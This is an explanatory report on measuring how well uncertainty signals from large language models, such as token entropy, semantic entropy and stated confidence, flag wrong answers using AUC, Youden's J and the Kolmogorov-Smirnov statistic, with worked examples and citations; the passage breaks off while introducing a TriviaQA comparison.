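# Using AUC and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic to judge whether an uncertainty signal separates correct from incorrect model outputs

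## What does it mean for an uncertainty signal to flag errors?

An uncertainty signal is a number attached to a machine-learning model's output that should be higher when the output is less reliable. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so the wording alone rarely reveals an error. A signal that flagged errors would let people check only the doubtful answers. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions a clinical system that passes uncertain diagnoses to a specialist. To test a signal, researchers collect outputs whose correctness they know and compare the signal's values on the wrong outputs with its values on the right ones. They often summarise the comparison with the area under the ROC curve (AUC, also written AUROC) and the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov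 (KS) statistic.

### The verdict and the signal

Every output in such a test must be marked correct or incorrect. This is easy for multiple-choice answers but harder for free text. If the reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and the model replies "the FBI", simply comparing the strings marks a right answer wrong. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, give this example and use a second language model as the judge. That is now common practice, though Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, warn that the judge can introduce its own biases.

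Every output also needs a signal, and most signals belong to one of three kinds.

**Token probability and entropy.** A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens is the probability of the whole answer. Long answers multiply more factors below one, so researchers usually average the logarithms instead. Token entropy also takes in the tokens that the model did not choose. At each position it is

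H = −Σ p log p,

summed over the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, a model that puts 0.99 on one token and 0.01 on another has an entropy of 0.06 at that position, and a model that splits evenly between two tokens has 0.69. The mean or the maximum over all positions then serves as the signal for the answer. This takes only one run of the model, but it requires access to the probabilities, which some commercial providers keep hidden.

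One uncertainty signal is disagreement among repeated samples, which anyone who can query a model can measure by asking the same question several times. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) uses self-consistency, the share of samples that agree with the majority answer. If seven of ten samples agree, self-consistency is 0.7 and the uncertainty signal is 0.3.

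Entropy over exact strings overstates a model's uncertainty when the model words the same answer in different ways. Suppose ten samples on the capital of France come back as "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" three times and "France's capital Paris" twice. The entropy over these strings is 1.03, although all ten give the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoids this by first grouping the samples by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, and the entropy is computed over the groups. The Paris samples form one group, so their semantic entropy is zero. Five samples for Paris and five for Lyon would give 0.69. (This simple version counts samples; another weights them by their token probabilities.) The repeated samples are used only to compute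 the signal. Farquhar and colleagues drew a separate answer to mark as right or wrong, using a low temperature, which favours the model's most likely words.

Signals based on sampling miss errors that a model makes consistently. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it in every sample, and the signal will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not address such cases. A confident error is an incorrect output on which the signal shows little or no uncertainty.

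**Stated confidence.** The model can also state its confidence as a percentage, such as "90% sure", and 100% minus that number is an uncertainty signal. This needs only one run and no access to the model's internals. But the numbers bunch together. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) drew ten responses per question from three small open models. Fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the values clustered at the top of the scale for incorrect answers too.

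Researchers also train small classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activations, as Sarfati and colleagues did. The same test applies to the resulting number wherever it comes from.

These signals are not interchangeable, and there is no settled ranking among them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions about stated and token confidence, and shows that which one performs better can depend on the measurement method, even on identical answers.

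### Thresholds, hits and false alarms

In an invented example, a model produces twelve outputs, eight correct and four incorrect. The error rate, the share of outputs that are incorrect, is 4/12, or one third.

| Outputs | Uncertainty signals |
|---|---|
| Correct (8) | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 |
| Incorrect (4) | 0.25, 0.50, 0.60, 0.90 |

The incorrect outputs tend to have higher signals, but the two groups overlap. The correct output at 0.70 has a higher signal than three of the four incorrect ones, and the incorrect output at 0.25 has a lower signal than half of the correct ones. With thousands of outputs instead of twelve, a histogram of each group would show two overlapping humps. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) draws this picture for people who rate their confidence in their own answers. The distance between the humps measures how well a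 person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Being more confident or more hesitant about everything can shift both humps along the scale without changing the distance between them.

Turning a signal into a decision takes a threshold. The user flags an output, that is, marks it as suspect, if its signal reaches the threshold. Two rates describe the result. The hit rate is the share of incorrect outputs that receive a flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that receive one. (Other names for them are the true positive rate and the false positive rate.)

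A threshold of 0.50 flags five of the twelve outputs. Three are incorrect (0.50, 0.60 and 0.90) and two are correct (0.55 and 0.70), so the hit rate is 3/4, or 75%, and the false-alarm rate is 2/8, or 25%. This threshold misses the error at 0.25. Catching it requires lowering the threshold to 0.25, which raises the hit rate to 4/4, or 100%. But the lower threshold also flags the correct outputs at 0.30 and 0.40, which doubles the false-alarm rate to 4/8, or 50%.

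The hit rate is a fraction of the errors and the false-alarm rate is a fraction of the correct outputs, so neither depends on the error rate. If there were ten copies of every correct output and still four errors, the hit rate at the threshold of 0.50 would stay at 75% and the false-alarm rate at 25%, but twenty of the twenty-three flags would fall on correct outputs.

The ROC curve plots the hit rate (vertical axis) against the false-alarm rate (horizontal axis) at every threshold. At a threshold above 0.90, no output is flagged, so the curve starts at the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, each incorrect output it passes moves the curve up by 1/4, and each correct output moves it right by 1/8. In the example, the curve goes up, right, up, right, up, right, right, up, and then right four times to the top right corner. A perfect signal would give four steps up before the first step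 right. With enough outputs, the curve for a signal unrelated to correctness would stay near the diagonal, where the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate and flagging does no better than chance. The AUC is the area under the curve, and the KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between the curve and the diagonal.

### Where ROC analysis comes from

ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from radar. According to *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, engineers used ROC plots around the Second World War to tell real echoes from false blips, and signal detection theory, the study of how observers pick out a signal from noise, soon adopted them. In 1959 Clarke, Birdsall and Tanner distinguished two types of ROC curve. Type 1 concerns the outside world (was there a tone?), and type 2 concerns whether the observer's own answer was right. Testing a model's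 uncertainty signal is a type 2 problem. Medicine came to the method through the radiologist Lee Lusted, though histories differ on the date. *Interrelationships Among Sensitivity, Precision, Accuracy, Specificity and Predictive Values in Bioassays* says he pointed out its potential in 1960, while *Experimental system for measurement of radiologists’ performance by visual search task* says it was introduced into radiology in 1971. Radiologists in these studies rate how likely a lesion is instead of answering yes or no, which gives the graded scale an ROC curve needs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, then proposed the AUC as a standard measure of how well neural networks' own probabilities reveal their mistakes, and tested it on images, text and speech.

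### Which class counts as positive

ROC analysis calls one of the two groups "positive", and the choice is a convention. Here the incorrect outputs are positive, because they are what we want to detect, and a higher signal means more uncertainty. Many papers, including those by Del and colleagues and Sarfati and colleagues, instead treat correct answers as positive and score them by confidence, so a higher score means a safer answer. The choice also changes the names of the errors. Fleming and Lau call high confidence in a wrong answer a type 2 false alarm, but under the convention here it is a miss.

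The AUC survives the switch as long as both parts of it change together. Write E for the confidence score of a random incorrect output and S for that of a random correct one. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that

P(S > E) = P(−E > −S).

Treating correct outputs as the positives and ranking by confidence gives the same AUC as treating errors as the positives and ranking by uncertainty, because a correct output has higher confidence than an incorrect one exactly when the incorrect one has higher uncertainty. Individual points on the curve do change. In the example, the threshold of 0.25 gives a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 50% when errors are the positives. When correct outputs are the positives, the same threshold accepts four of the eight correct outputs and none of the incorrect ones, so the hit rate is 50% and the false-alarm rate is 0%. Switching the positive class without reversing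 the signal turns an AUC of 0.80 into 0.20. An AUC well below 0.5 in a results table is therefore worth checking for a reversed sign before concluding that the signal tends to assign higher uncertainty to correct outputs.

Unlike AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve depends on whether correct or incorrect outputs count as positive. The curve plots the share of flagged outputs that are actually positive against the hit rate. Hendrycks and Gimpel report both measures for their classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The AUC was 93% either way, but the precision-recall area was 100% after rounding with correct outputs as positive and 43% with incorrect outputs as positive.

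### Discrimination and calibration

Hit rates and false-alarm rates measure discrimination, which is how well the signal ranks incorrect outputs above correct ones. This is different from calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, answers with a stated confidence of 70% are right 70% of the time. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Outputs are grouped into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between each bin's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of outputs in the bin.

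A signal can be well calibrated without separating correct from incorrect outputs, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model states a confidence of two thirds for each of the twelve outputs above. Two thirds of them are correct, so the calibration error is zero. But because all twelve confidences are the same, any threshold flags either every output or none. Wang and colleagues describe this case, and *CALIBER* (2026) gives it as the reason calibration error can mislead when reported alone.

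In the reverse case, a signal discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. Fleming and Lau imagine a person taking a general knowledge quiz who gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one, and gets 60% of the answers right. A threshold of 85% separates all her errors from her correct answers. But her answers at 90% are always right and those at 80% never are, so her calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38.

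For flagging errors, the quiz-taker's fault is less serious because it can be corrected. Once someone has noticed the pattern, they can read her 90% as 100% and her 80% as 0%, which removes the calibration error. This relabelling keeps the order of the outputs, and Sarfati and colleagues point out that the AUC depends only on that order. Relabelling can't fix the constant confidence, which doesn't rank the outputs at all. Calibration also applies only to some signals. An entropy of 1.03 is not a probability, and agreement among a handful of samples changes in coarse steps. Del and colleagues chose the AUC over calibration measures partly for that reason.

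Calibration can also improve in real training runs without confidence getting better at separating correct from incorrect answers. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward that penalises the squared difference between stated confidence and correctness. Calibration error fell during training, but the AUC did not rise. The model mostly used a few confidence values, and it shifted answers among them until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. It did not learn to give lower confidence to the answers that were more likely to be wrong.

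## What does an AUC value say?

The AUC is the probability that a random incorrect output has a higher uncertainty signal than a random correct one, with ties counting half. Write X for the signal of the incorrect output and Y for the signal of the correct one. Then

AUC = P(X > Y) + ½ P(X = Y).

On a test set, this probability, the AUC, is the share of all pairs of one incorrect and one correct output in which the incorrect output has the higher signal. A tie counts as half a pair.

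The twelve outputs in the earlier example make 4 × 8 = 32 pairs. The correct outputs have signals of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70, and there are no ties.

| Signal of the incorrect output | Correct outputs with a lower signal |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 6 |
| 0.60 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 8 |
| Total | 25 of 32 |

The AUC is 25/32, or 0.78.

### Why the pair count is an area

The ROC curve for these outputs runs across a grid of 32 rectangles, four high and eight wide. Each row belongs to one incorrect output and each column to one correct output, both in order of falling signal. As the threshold falls, the curve goes up when it passes an incorrect output and right when it passes a correct one. A rectangle therefore lies under the curve exactly when its incorrect output has a higher signal than its correct output. The eight columns have 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 4 rectangles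 under the curve, or 25 in total. Each has an area of 1/32, so the area under the curve is 25/32.

A tie between a correct and an incorrect output adds half a rectangle to the area under the curve. Suppose the correct output at 0.55 had a signal of 0.60 instead, the same as one of the incorrect outputs. The threshold would reach both at once, so the curve would cut diagonally through their rectangle and leave half of it below the line. The AUC would then be 24.5/32, or 0.77.

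Counting pairs is slow with thousands of outputs, and ranks give the same answer faster. When all twelve outputs are ranked from the lowest signal to the highest, the incorrect ones have ranks 5, 8, 10 and 12, which add up to 35. An output's rank is one more than the number of outputs below it, so this sum also counts each incorrect output itself and the incorrect outputs below it. These contribute 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. Subtracting them leaves 25, the number of pairs in which the incorrect output is higher. This number is the Mann-Whitney U, and dividing it by the total number of pairs gives the AUC. Tied outputs share the average of their ranks, which again gives each tied pair half credit.

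### What 0.78 does not mean

Sorting outputs takes a threshold, and AUC is computed without choosing one, so an AUC of 0.78 doesn't mean that the signal sorts 78% of outputs correctly. In the example, no threshold does better than 0.50, which sorts nine of the twelve outputs correctly, or 75%. If there were ten copies of every correct output, flagging nothing would sort 80 of 84 correctly, or 95%, and the AUC would still be 0.78.

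Nor is 0.78 the chance that a flagged output is wrong. At the threshold of 0.50 that chance is three in five.

The AUC measures how well a signal picks out the correct output from a pair in which one is right and the other wrong. People who use a model rarely know that they have such a pair, but researchers can test a model on one. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, two questions at a time and asked which one it was more likely to answer correctly. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model chose the question it got right in 75% of the pairs where it got one right and the other wrong. When the same model stated its confidence for one question at a time, the AUC was only 0.53. The two results are not fully comparable, because the researchers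 used only pairs of questions that differed in self-consistency. Still, the gap suggests that a low AUC for stated confidence can partly reflect how the model reports its confidence.

### What changes the AUC and what leaves it alone

**Rescaling.** Because only the order of the signals matters, doubling or squaring every signal in the example leaves the AUC at 0.78. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, works through a practical case. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among options supplied by the user, reports its confidence as

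(kp − 1)/(k − 1),

where p is the probability of the chosen option and k is the number of options. With k fixed, this formula preserves order, so any threshold on p has a matching threshold on the reported confidence that accepts the same answers. The AUC is then the same for both.

This no longer holds if k varies between questions. A probability of 0.70 with two options becomes a confidence of 0.40, while 0.60 with five options becomes 0.50, so the order of the two answers reverses. Brom points out that entropy can also change the order when there are three or more options. A split of 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24 is more certain than a split of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 by top probability, but less certain by entropy. Two signals computed from the same probabilities can therefore have different AUCs.

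Steyvers and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to pure rescaling. They trained one version of GPT-4.1-mini to state its self-consistency as its confidence, and another to state the accuracy observed at each level of self-consistency. If eight of ten samples agreed, for example, the second version might state a confidence of 0.35. Its calibration error was 0.27 lower than the first version's, but its AUC differed by only 0.01, within the margin of error.

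Changing only the error rate does not change the AUC. Replacing each correct output with ten copies that have the same signal turns 25 correctly ranked pairs of 32 into 250 of 320, and the AUC stays at 0.78. In practice, whatever changes the error rate usually changes the signals too. When Steyvers and colleagues prepared their GSM8K data, they removed many questions on which all ten samples agreed. Accuracy fell from 46% in the full set to 23% in the test set, and the AUC of self-consistency fell from 0.86 to 0.80. The model and the signal were the same, but the test set had lost many of the answers with the lowest uncertainty.

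AUC compares pairs of correct and incorrect outputs, so it is undefined when a test set's outputs are all correct or all wrong. This matters when researchers compute a separate AUC for each person or topic. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a study of people who learn with AI assistants, compared each participant's confidence with their answers on a six-question test. It had to exclude everyone who got all six right or all six wrong. The reported degrees of freedom imply that only about 400 of 704 participants remained.

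An AUC of 1 means that every incorrect output has a higher signal than every correct one, and a signal unrelated to correctness would get 0.5 on average. A signal with an AUC well below 0.5 is informative once reversed, but reversing one just under 0.5 helps little. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested the probability that Ministral-8B, a small open model, gives to its own answer being true. The AUC was 0.471 on one set of questions and 0.491 on another. Reversing the signal would give 0.529 and 0.509, which are barely better than chance.

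Some fields, such as credit scoring, instead report the Gini coefficient, 2 × AUC − 1, which is 0 at chance level rather than 0.5. It equals the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. In the example, that is 25/32 − 7/32 = 0.56.

### Ties and coarse confidence scales

Token probabilities have many decimal places, so two outputs rarely get exactly the same value, but ties are common when models state their confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. The most common value covered between 35.6% and 68.4% of a model's answers, and the top three together covered between 78.2% and 92.1%. If a value given for 68.4% of answers were equally common among right and wrong ones, 47% of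 all pairs of one right and one wrong answer would tie at that value alone.

Rounding can have the same effect on probabilities. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and Brom found that about three quarters of Jev's answers gave one option a probability of exactly 1.00.

With this many ties, the rule for scoring them can decide whether a signal looks useful. Suppose that 70% of a model's correct answers and 50% of its incorrect answers have the same top confidence, and that the rest have lower values. There are four kinds of pairs:

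| Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Share of pairs | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top confidence | Lower | 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% | Right |
| Top confidence | Top confidence | 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% | Tied |
| Lower | Top confidence | 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% | Wrong |
| Lower | Lower | 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% | Depends on the lower values |

Half credit for the ties at the top adds 0.175 to the AUC, bringing it to between 0.525 and 0.675, depending on the last row. The signal carries some information, because top confidence is more common among correct answers. But without credit for ties, its AUC is between 0.35 and 0.50, no higher than the value that normally indicates chance performance.

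Published formulas treat ties differently. Brom gives a tie half credit, as in the definition above. Steyvers and colleagues define the AUC as C/P, where P is the number of pairs and C is the number in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, so a tie gets no credit. If the signal is the same for every output, Brom's formula gives an AUC of 0.5, which is right for a signal that carries no information. C/P gives 0, the value for a signal that puts every pair in the wrong order. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the AUC as undefined when confidence is constant.

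Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that their software gave half credit for ties anyway. Before training, GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence clustered at values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and the AUC was 0.52 and 0.53 on two of the three question sets. An uninformative signal spread evenly over three values would tie in a third of pairs, so C/P would be about 0.33. A later comparison also suggests half credit. The researchers trained one version of the model with slightly noisy confidence values and another without the noise. On a set of trivia questions, the first version used 81 distinct values and the second only 12. The second should have had more ties and, under C/P, a lower AUC, but its AUC averaged over the test sets was 0.77, against 0.76 for the version trained with noise.

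This result also shows that a coarse scale does not necessarily make a signal worse. Twelve values can rank answers about as well as 81 if the answers are spread over them. The ranking gets worse when many right and wrong answers share the same value.

Hager and colleagues likewise describe the AUC without mentioning ties, as the chance that a correct answer is in a higher confidence bin than an incorrect one. But they computed it with scikit-learn, a software library that joins the points of the ROC curve with straight lines and so gives ties half credit. Ties matter in their study because every signal had only five levels. Their trained models stated one of five levels from "very low" to "very high", and the researchers sorted the competing methods' continuous signals into five bins to match.

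Sorting the twelve outputs of the example into five bins of equal width, from 0 to 0.2 and so on, turns five pairs into ties.

| Signal | AUC, ties count half | AUC, ties count nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Five bins | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Same value for every output | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Anyone unsure how a program scores ties can give it a constant signal and see whether it returns 0.5.

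### An average over every false-alarm rate

The area under the ROC curve is also the equally weighted average of the hit rate over all false-alarm rates. In the example, the hit rates over the eight columns are 25%, 50%, 75%, 75% and then four times 100%, which average 78%. The last four columns contribute 16 of the 25 rectangles, but they cover false-alarm rates above 50%, where the user would be flagging more than half of all correct outputs. Someone who can accept a false-alarm rate of at most 25% only uses the first two columns, where the average hit rate is 37.5%. Two signals with the same AUC can therefore differ in usefulness.

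Critics of the AUC in medicine have similarly called it clinically irrelevant. Janssens (2017), in *A more intuitive interpretation of the area under the ROC curve*, traces most of this criticism to the way textbooks introduce the curve, as a classifier's performance across all possible thresholds. The curve can also be read as another way of drawing two distributions, here the signal's values for correct and for incorrect outputs, and the AUC then measures how far apart they are. This makes the AUC useful for describing a signal. It is less useful for choosing a threshold, because it gives as much weight to false-alarm rates that nobody would accept as to those a user might choose.

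Ties make this problem worse, because part of the area can belong to false-alarm rates that no threshold produces. In the earlier example, the model gives top confidence to 70% of its correct answers and 50% of its incorrect answers. Flagging everything below top confidence gives a false-alarm rate of 30% and a hit rate of 50%. The only threshold that flags more answers flags all of them. The ROC curve between these two points is a straight line, with an area of 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525 under it. The AUC of this signal is at most 0.675, so more than three quarters of it comes from false-alarm rates that the user could reach only by flagging some of the top-confidence answers at random.

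## What does the KS statistic say, and how is it tied to AUC?

The AUC averages the hit rate over every false-alarm rate, including many that no user would accept. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic instead measures how far apart the two groups are at the single threshold that separates them best. For any value t, let C(t) be the share of correct outputs with a signal below t, and W(t) the share of wrong outputs with a signal below t. These are the cumulative distributions of the two groups, and KS is the largest gap between them:

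KS = max |C(t) − W(t)|.

(Textbooks usually count outputs at or below t, which gives the same maximum.)

In the example of twelve outputs, six of the eight correct outputs have signals below 0.50, but only one of the four incorrect outputs does. The gap at t = 0.50 is 6/8 − 1/4 = 0.5. No other value of t gives a larger gap, so KS is 0.5.

### The gap on the ROC curve

A threshold of t leaves the outputs below t unflagged. C(t) is therefore one minus the false-alarm rate, W(t) is one minus the hit rate, and

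C(t) − W(t) = hit rate − false-alarm rate.

On the ROC plot, the hit rate is the height of the curve, and the false-alarm rate is the height of the diagonal directly below. Their difference is therefore the vertical gap between the curve and the diagonal.

In medicine this difference is called Youden's J, after W. J. Youden, who proposed it in 1950 as a summary of a diagnostic test, though C. S. Peirce had published the same formula in 1884. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, calculates a J for every threshold, while *Transformation models for ROC analysis* (2022) uses the name only for the largest difference. In this report, each threshold has its own J, and KS is the largest J.

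| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1/4 | 0/8 | 0.250 |
| 0.70 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.125 |
| 0.60 | 2/4 | 1/8 | 0.375 |
| 0.55 | 2/4 | 2/8 | 0.250 |
| **0.50** | **3/4** | **2/8** | **0.500** |
| 0.40 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 0.375 |
| 0.30 | 3/4 | 4/8 | 0.250 |
| **0.25** | **4/4** | **4/8** | **0.500** |
| 0.20 | 4/4 | 5/8 | 0.375 |
| 0.15 | 4/4 | 6/8 | 0.250 |
| 0.10 | 4/4 | 7/8 | 0.125 |
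| 0.05 | 4/4 | 8/8 | 0.000 |

Two thresholds share the maximum, but they are very different policies. The lower one catches the error that the higher one misses, but it doubles the false alarms. The better choice depends on how much worse a missed error is than a needless check, which KS does not measure. The Youden index therefore supplies two thresholds in this example, although *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) counts supplying a threshold as an advantage of the index over the AUC.

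J is 0 on the diagonal, where flagging does no better than chance. At the threshold of 0.50, the signal catches 75% of the errors and random flagging with the same false-alarm rate would catch 25%, so J is 50 percentage points.

Like the AUC, J can also be computed by counting pairs. A threshold splits a pair correctly if it flags only the incorrect output, and wrongly if it flags only the correct one. Baranovski shows that J is the share of pairs split correctly minus the share split wrongly. The threshold of 0.50 splits 3 × 6 = 18 of the 32 pairs correctly and 1 × 2 = 2 wrongly, so J is again (18 − 2)/32 = 0.5.

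The AUC comes from the same table as KS, which is the largest J in the last column. The AUC equals one half plus the average J, with each threshold weighted by the share of outputs that have that signal value. In the example, each threshold has one output, so the weights are equal. The twelve values of J add up to 3.375 and average 0.281, so the AUC is 0.781, or 25/32.

When several outputs have the same signal value, the threshold passes them all at once, so J is defined only before and after the whole group. A program that sorts the outputs and updates J after each one can return the wrong KS. For example, if every output had the same signal value and the errors came first in the file, it would return 1 instead of 0.

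### From a statistical test to credit scoring

In 1933, Andrey Kolmogorov published the original test, which checks whether a sample could have come from a given distribution. Later that decade, Nikolai Smirnov extended it to compare two samples. The two-sample test starts from the hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution and rejects it if the gap is too large to be plausible by chance. For signals without ties, the size of gap that chance produces does not depend on the shape of the common distribution, so the test needs no assumption about it.

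For flagging errors, the size of the gap matters more than whether it is statistically significant. The test multiplies the gap by a factor that grows with sample size, so even a tiny gap becomes significant in a large enough sample. The KS statistic measures effect size and does not adjust for sample size, a point that *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) makes about the Youden index.

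Lenders adopted KS to judge credit scores, which should be low for borrowers who default and high for those who repay. According to Řezáč and Řezáč (2011), in *How to Measure the Quality of Credit Scoring Models*, KS is the most widely used measure in North America, while European lenders prefer the Gini coefficient. They consider KS ideal when the lender's cut-off is near the score where the gap is largest.

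Their own data show how far apart the two can be. Among 176,878 loans, of which 10.5% went bad, KS was 0.339, at a score of 2.556. Going by the means and standard deviations they report, a lender using that cut-off would reject about 36% of applicants, compared with the 5% to 20% they describe as usual. Rejecting the lowest-scoring 10% would have excluded 28% of the bad clients and 8% of the good ones, giving a J of only 0.20.

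### Converting between KS and AUC

The equal-variance normal model assumes that the signal is normally distributed in both groups with the same spread, and that the means are d′ standard deviations apart. AUC and the KS statistic then depend only on d′.

For the AUC, take the signal of a random incorrect output minus that of a random correct one. This difference is normal with mean d′ and standard deviation √2, and the AUC is the chance that it is positive:

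AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal.

For KS, the gap between the cumulative distributions grows as long as the correct outputs have the higher density, and it shrinks once the incorrect outputs do. It is therefore largest where the two densities cross, halfway between the means. At that point a share Φ(d′/2) of the correct outputs and a share 1 − Φ(d′/2) of the incorrect outputs lie below the threshold, so

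KS = 2Φ(d′/2) − 1.

| d′ | AUC | KS | Hit rate at the KS threshold | False-alarm rate at the KS threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 64% | 36% |
| 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 72% | 28% |
| 1.81 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 82% | 18% |

In this model, a KS of 0.45 and an AUC of 0.80 describe the same signal. The KS may look much worse, partly because an uninformative signal has a KS near 0 and an AUC near 0.5.

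The formulas worked well on the loan data, where the scores were close to normal and the means were 0.86 standard deviations apart. Řezáč and Řezáč got an AUC of 0.729 and a KS of 0.334 from the formulas, compared with 0.731 and 0.339 from the data. The formulas are much less promising for stated confidence, which bunches at a few high values.

*Transformation models for ROC analysis* gives KS as one minus the area that the two densities share, which is true only if the densities cross once. In the normal model, an AUC of 0.80 therefore corresponds to a 55% overlap.

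### Limits without the normal model

KS still limits what the AUC can be when the signal is not normally distributed, if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. The curve is concave if an output's chance of being wrong never falls as its signal rises.

Let f and h be the false-alarm rate and hit rate where the gap between them is largest, so that KS = h − f. If the ROC curve is concave, it lies on or above the straight lines joining the point (f, h) to the bottom left and top right corners. These lines and the diagonal form a triangle of area KS/2. The area below the diagonal is ½, so the AUC is at least (1 + KS)/2.

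The upper limit follows from the fact that the curve is never more than KS above the diagonal and never higher than 1. The area it must leave empty is a triangle in the top left corner with two sides of length 1 − KS. Hence

(1 + KS)/2 ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − KS)²/2.

| KS | Lowest AUC | AUC in the normal model | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
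| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

In the other direction, an AUC of 0.80 allows a KS anywhere from 0.37 to 0.60.

AUC equals the lower limit when the signal is yes-or-no, such as a second model's verdict that an answer is right or wrong, because the ROC curve then consists of only the two straight lines. In the earlier example, 70% of correct answers and 50% of incorrect answers had top confidence. Merging all lower confidence values into one turns this into a yes-or-no signal, with a KS of 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 and an AUC of 0.60.

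Two yes-or-no signals can have the same KS and AUC but catch very different shares of the errors. One that flags 40% of the errors and no correct outputs has a KS of 0.40 and an AUC of 0.70. So does one that flags every error along with 60% of the correct outputs. Someone with little time for checking would want the first, and someone who needs to catch every error would want the second.

A signal at the upper limit with a KS of 0.40 gives 40% of the errors a higher value than any correct output, and 40% of the correct outputs a lower value than any error. The remaining outputs of both kinds are mixed evenly in between. The user can catch 40% of the errors with no false alarms, catch all of them with a false-alarm rate of 60%, or choose any point on the line between those two.

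If the curve is not concave, the AUC can fall below the lower limit. For example, a model might give half of its errors higher signals than every correct output, and the other half, its confident errors, lower signals than every correct output. Half of all pairs are then in the right order, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as for a useless signal. But a threshold just above the correct outputs catches half of the errors with no false alarms, so KS is 0.5. The AUC hides this useful threshold because it averages over the whole curve.

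Both numbers understate how well this signal can separate the two groups, though. The groups don't overlap, and flagging both the highest and the lowest values would separate them perfectly. *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* notes more generally that an ROC curve describes one rule, flagging everything above a threshold, and that this rule may not be the best way to use the measurement.

### KS has no sign

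The usual, two-sided KS takes the absolute value of the gap, so a reversed signal gets the same score as the original. If someone enters confidence instead of uncertainty for the twelve outputs, the AUC drops from 0.78 to 0.22, which reveals the mistake, but KS stays at 0.5. In the equal-variance normal model, a KS of 0.45 can correspond to an AUC of either 0.80 or 0.20.

The two-sided KS statistic drops the sign of the difference. This is fine for testing whether two distributions differ, but someone who flags the highest values needs to know that errors tend to have high values. The one-sided form keeps the sign and takes the largest value of C(t) − W(t), which is 0.5 for the signal in the example and 0 for the reversed version. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* makes the same distinction for the Youden index. Reporting the AUC next to a two-sided KS, or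 looking at the histograms, usually shows the direction too.

### Five signals compared on TriviaQA

Studies of language models report AUC far more often than KS, but Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) report both in *Semantic Volume*. They had Llama3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small open model, answer trivia questions from TriviaQA. They counted an answer as wrong if its wording overlapped too little with the reference answer, a rule that agreed with human judgement in 95.1% of 1,000 cases. They kept 2,500 wrong and 2,500 correct answers.

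Two of the five signals, the entropy at the last token and the log probability of the text, use token probabilities. The other three use 20 sampled answers per question. Lexical similarity measures how alike the samples' wording is, and semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning. Semantic volume, which the researchers propose, represents each sample's meaning as a vector and calculates the volume that the vectors span. When samples agree, their vectors point in similar directions and span little volume.

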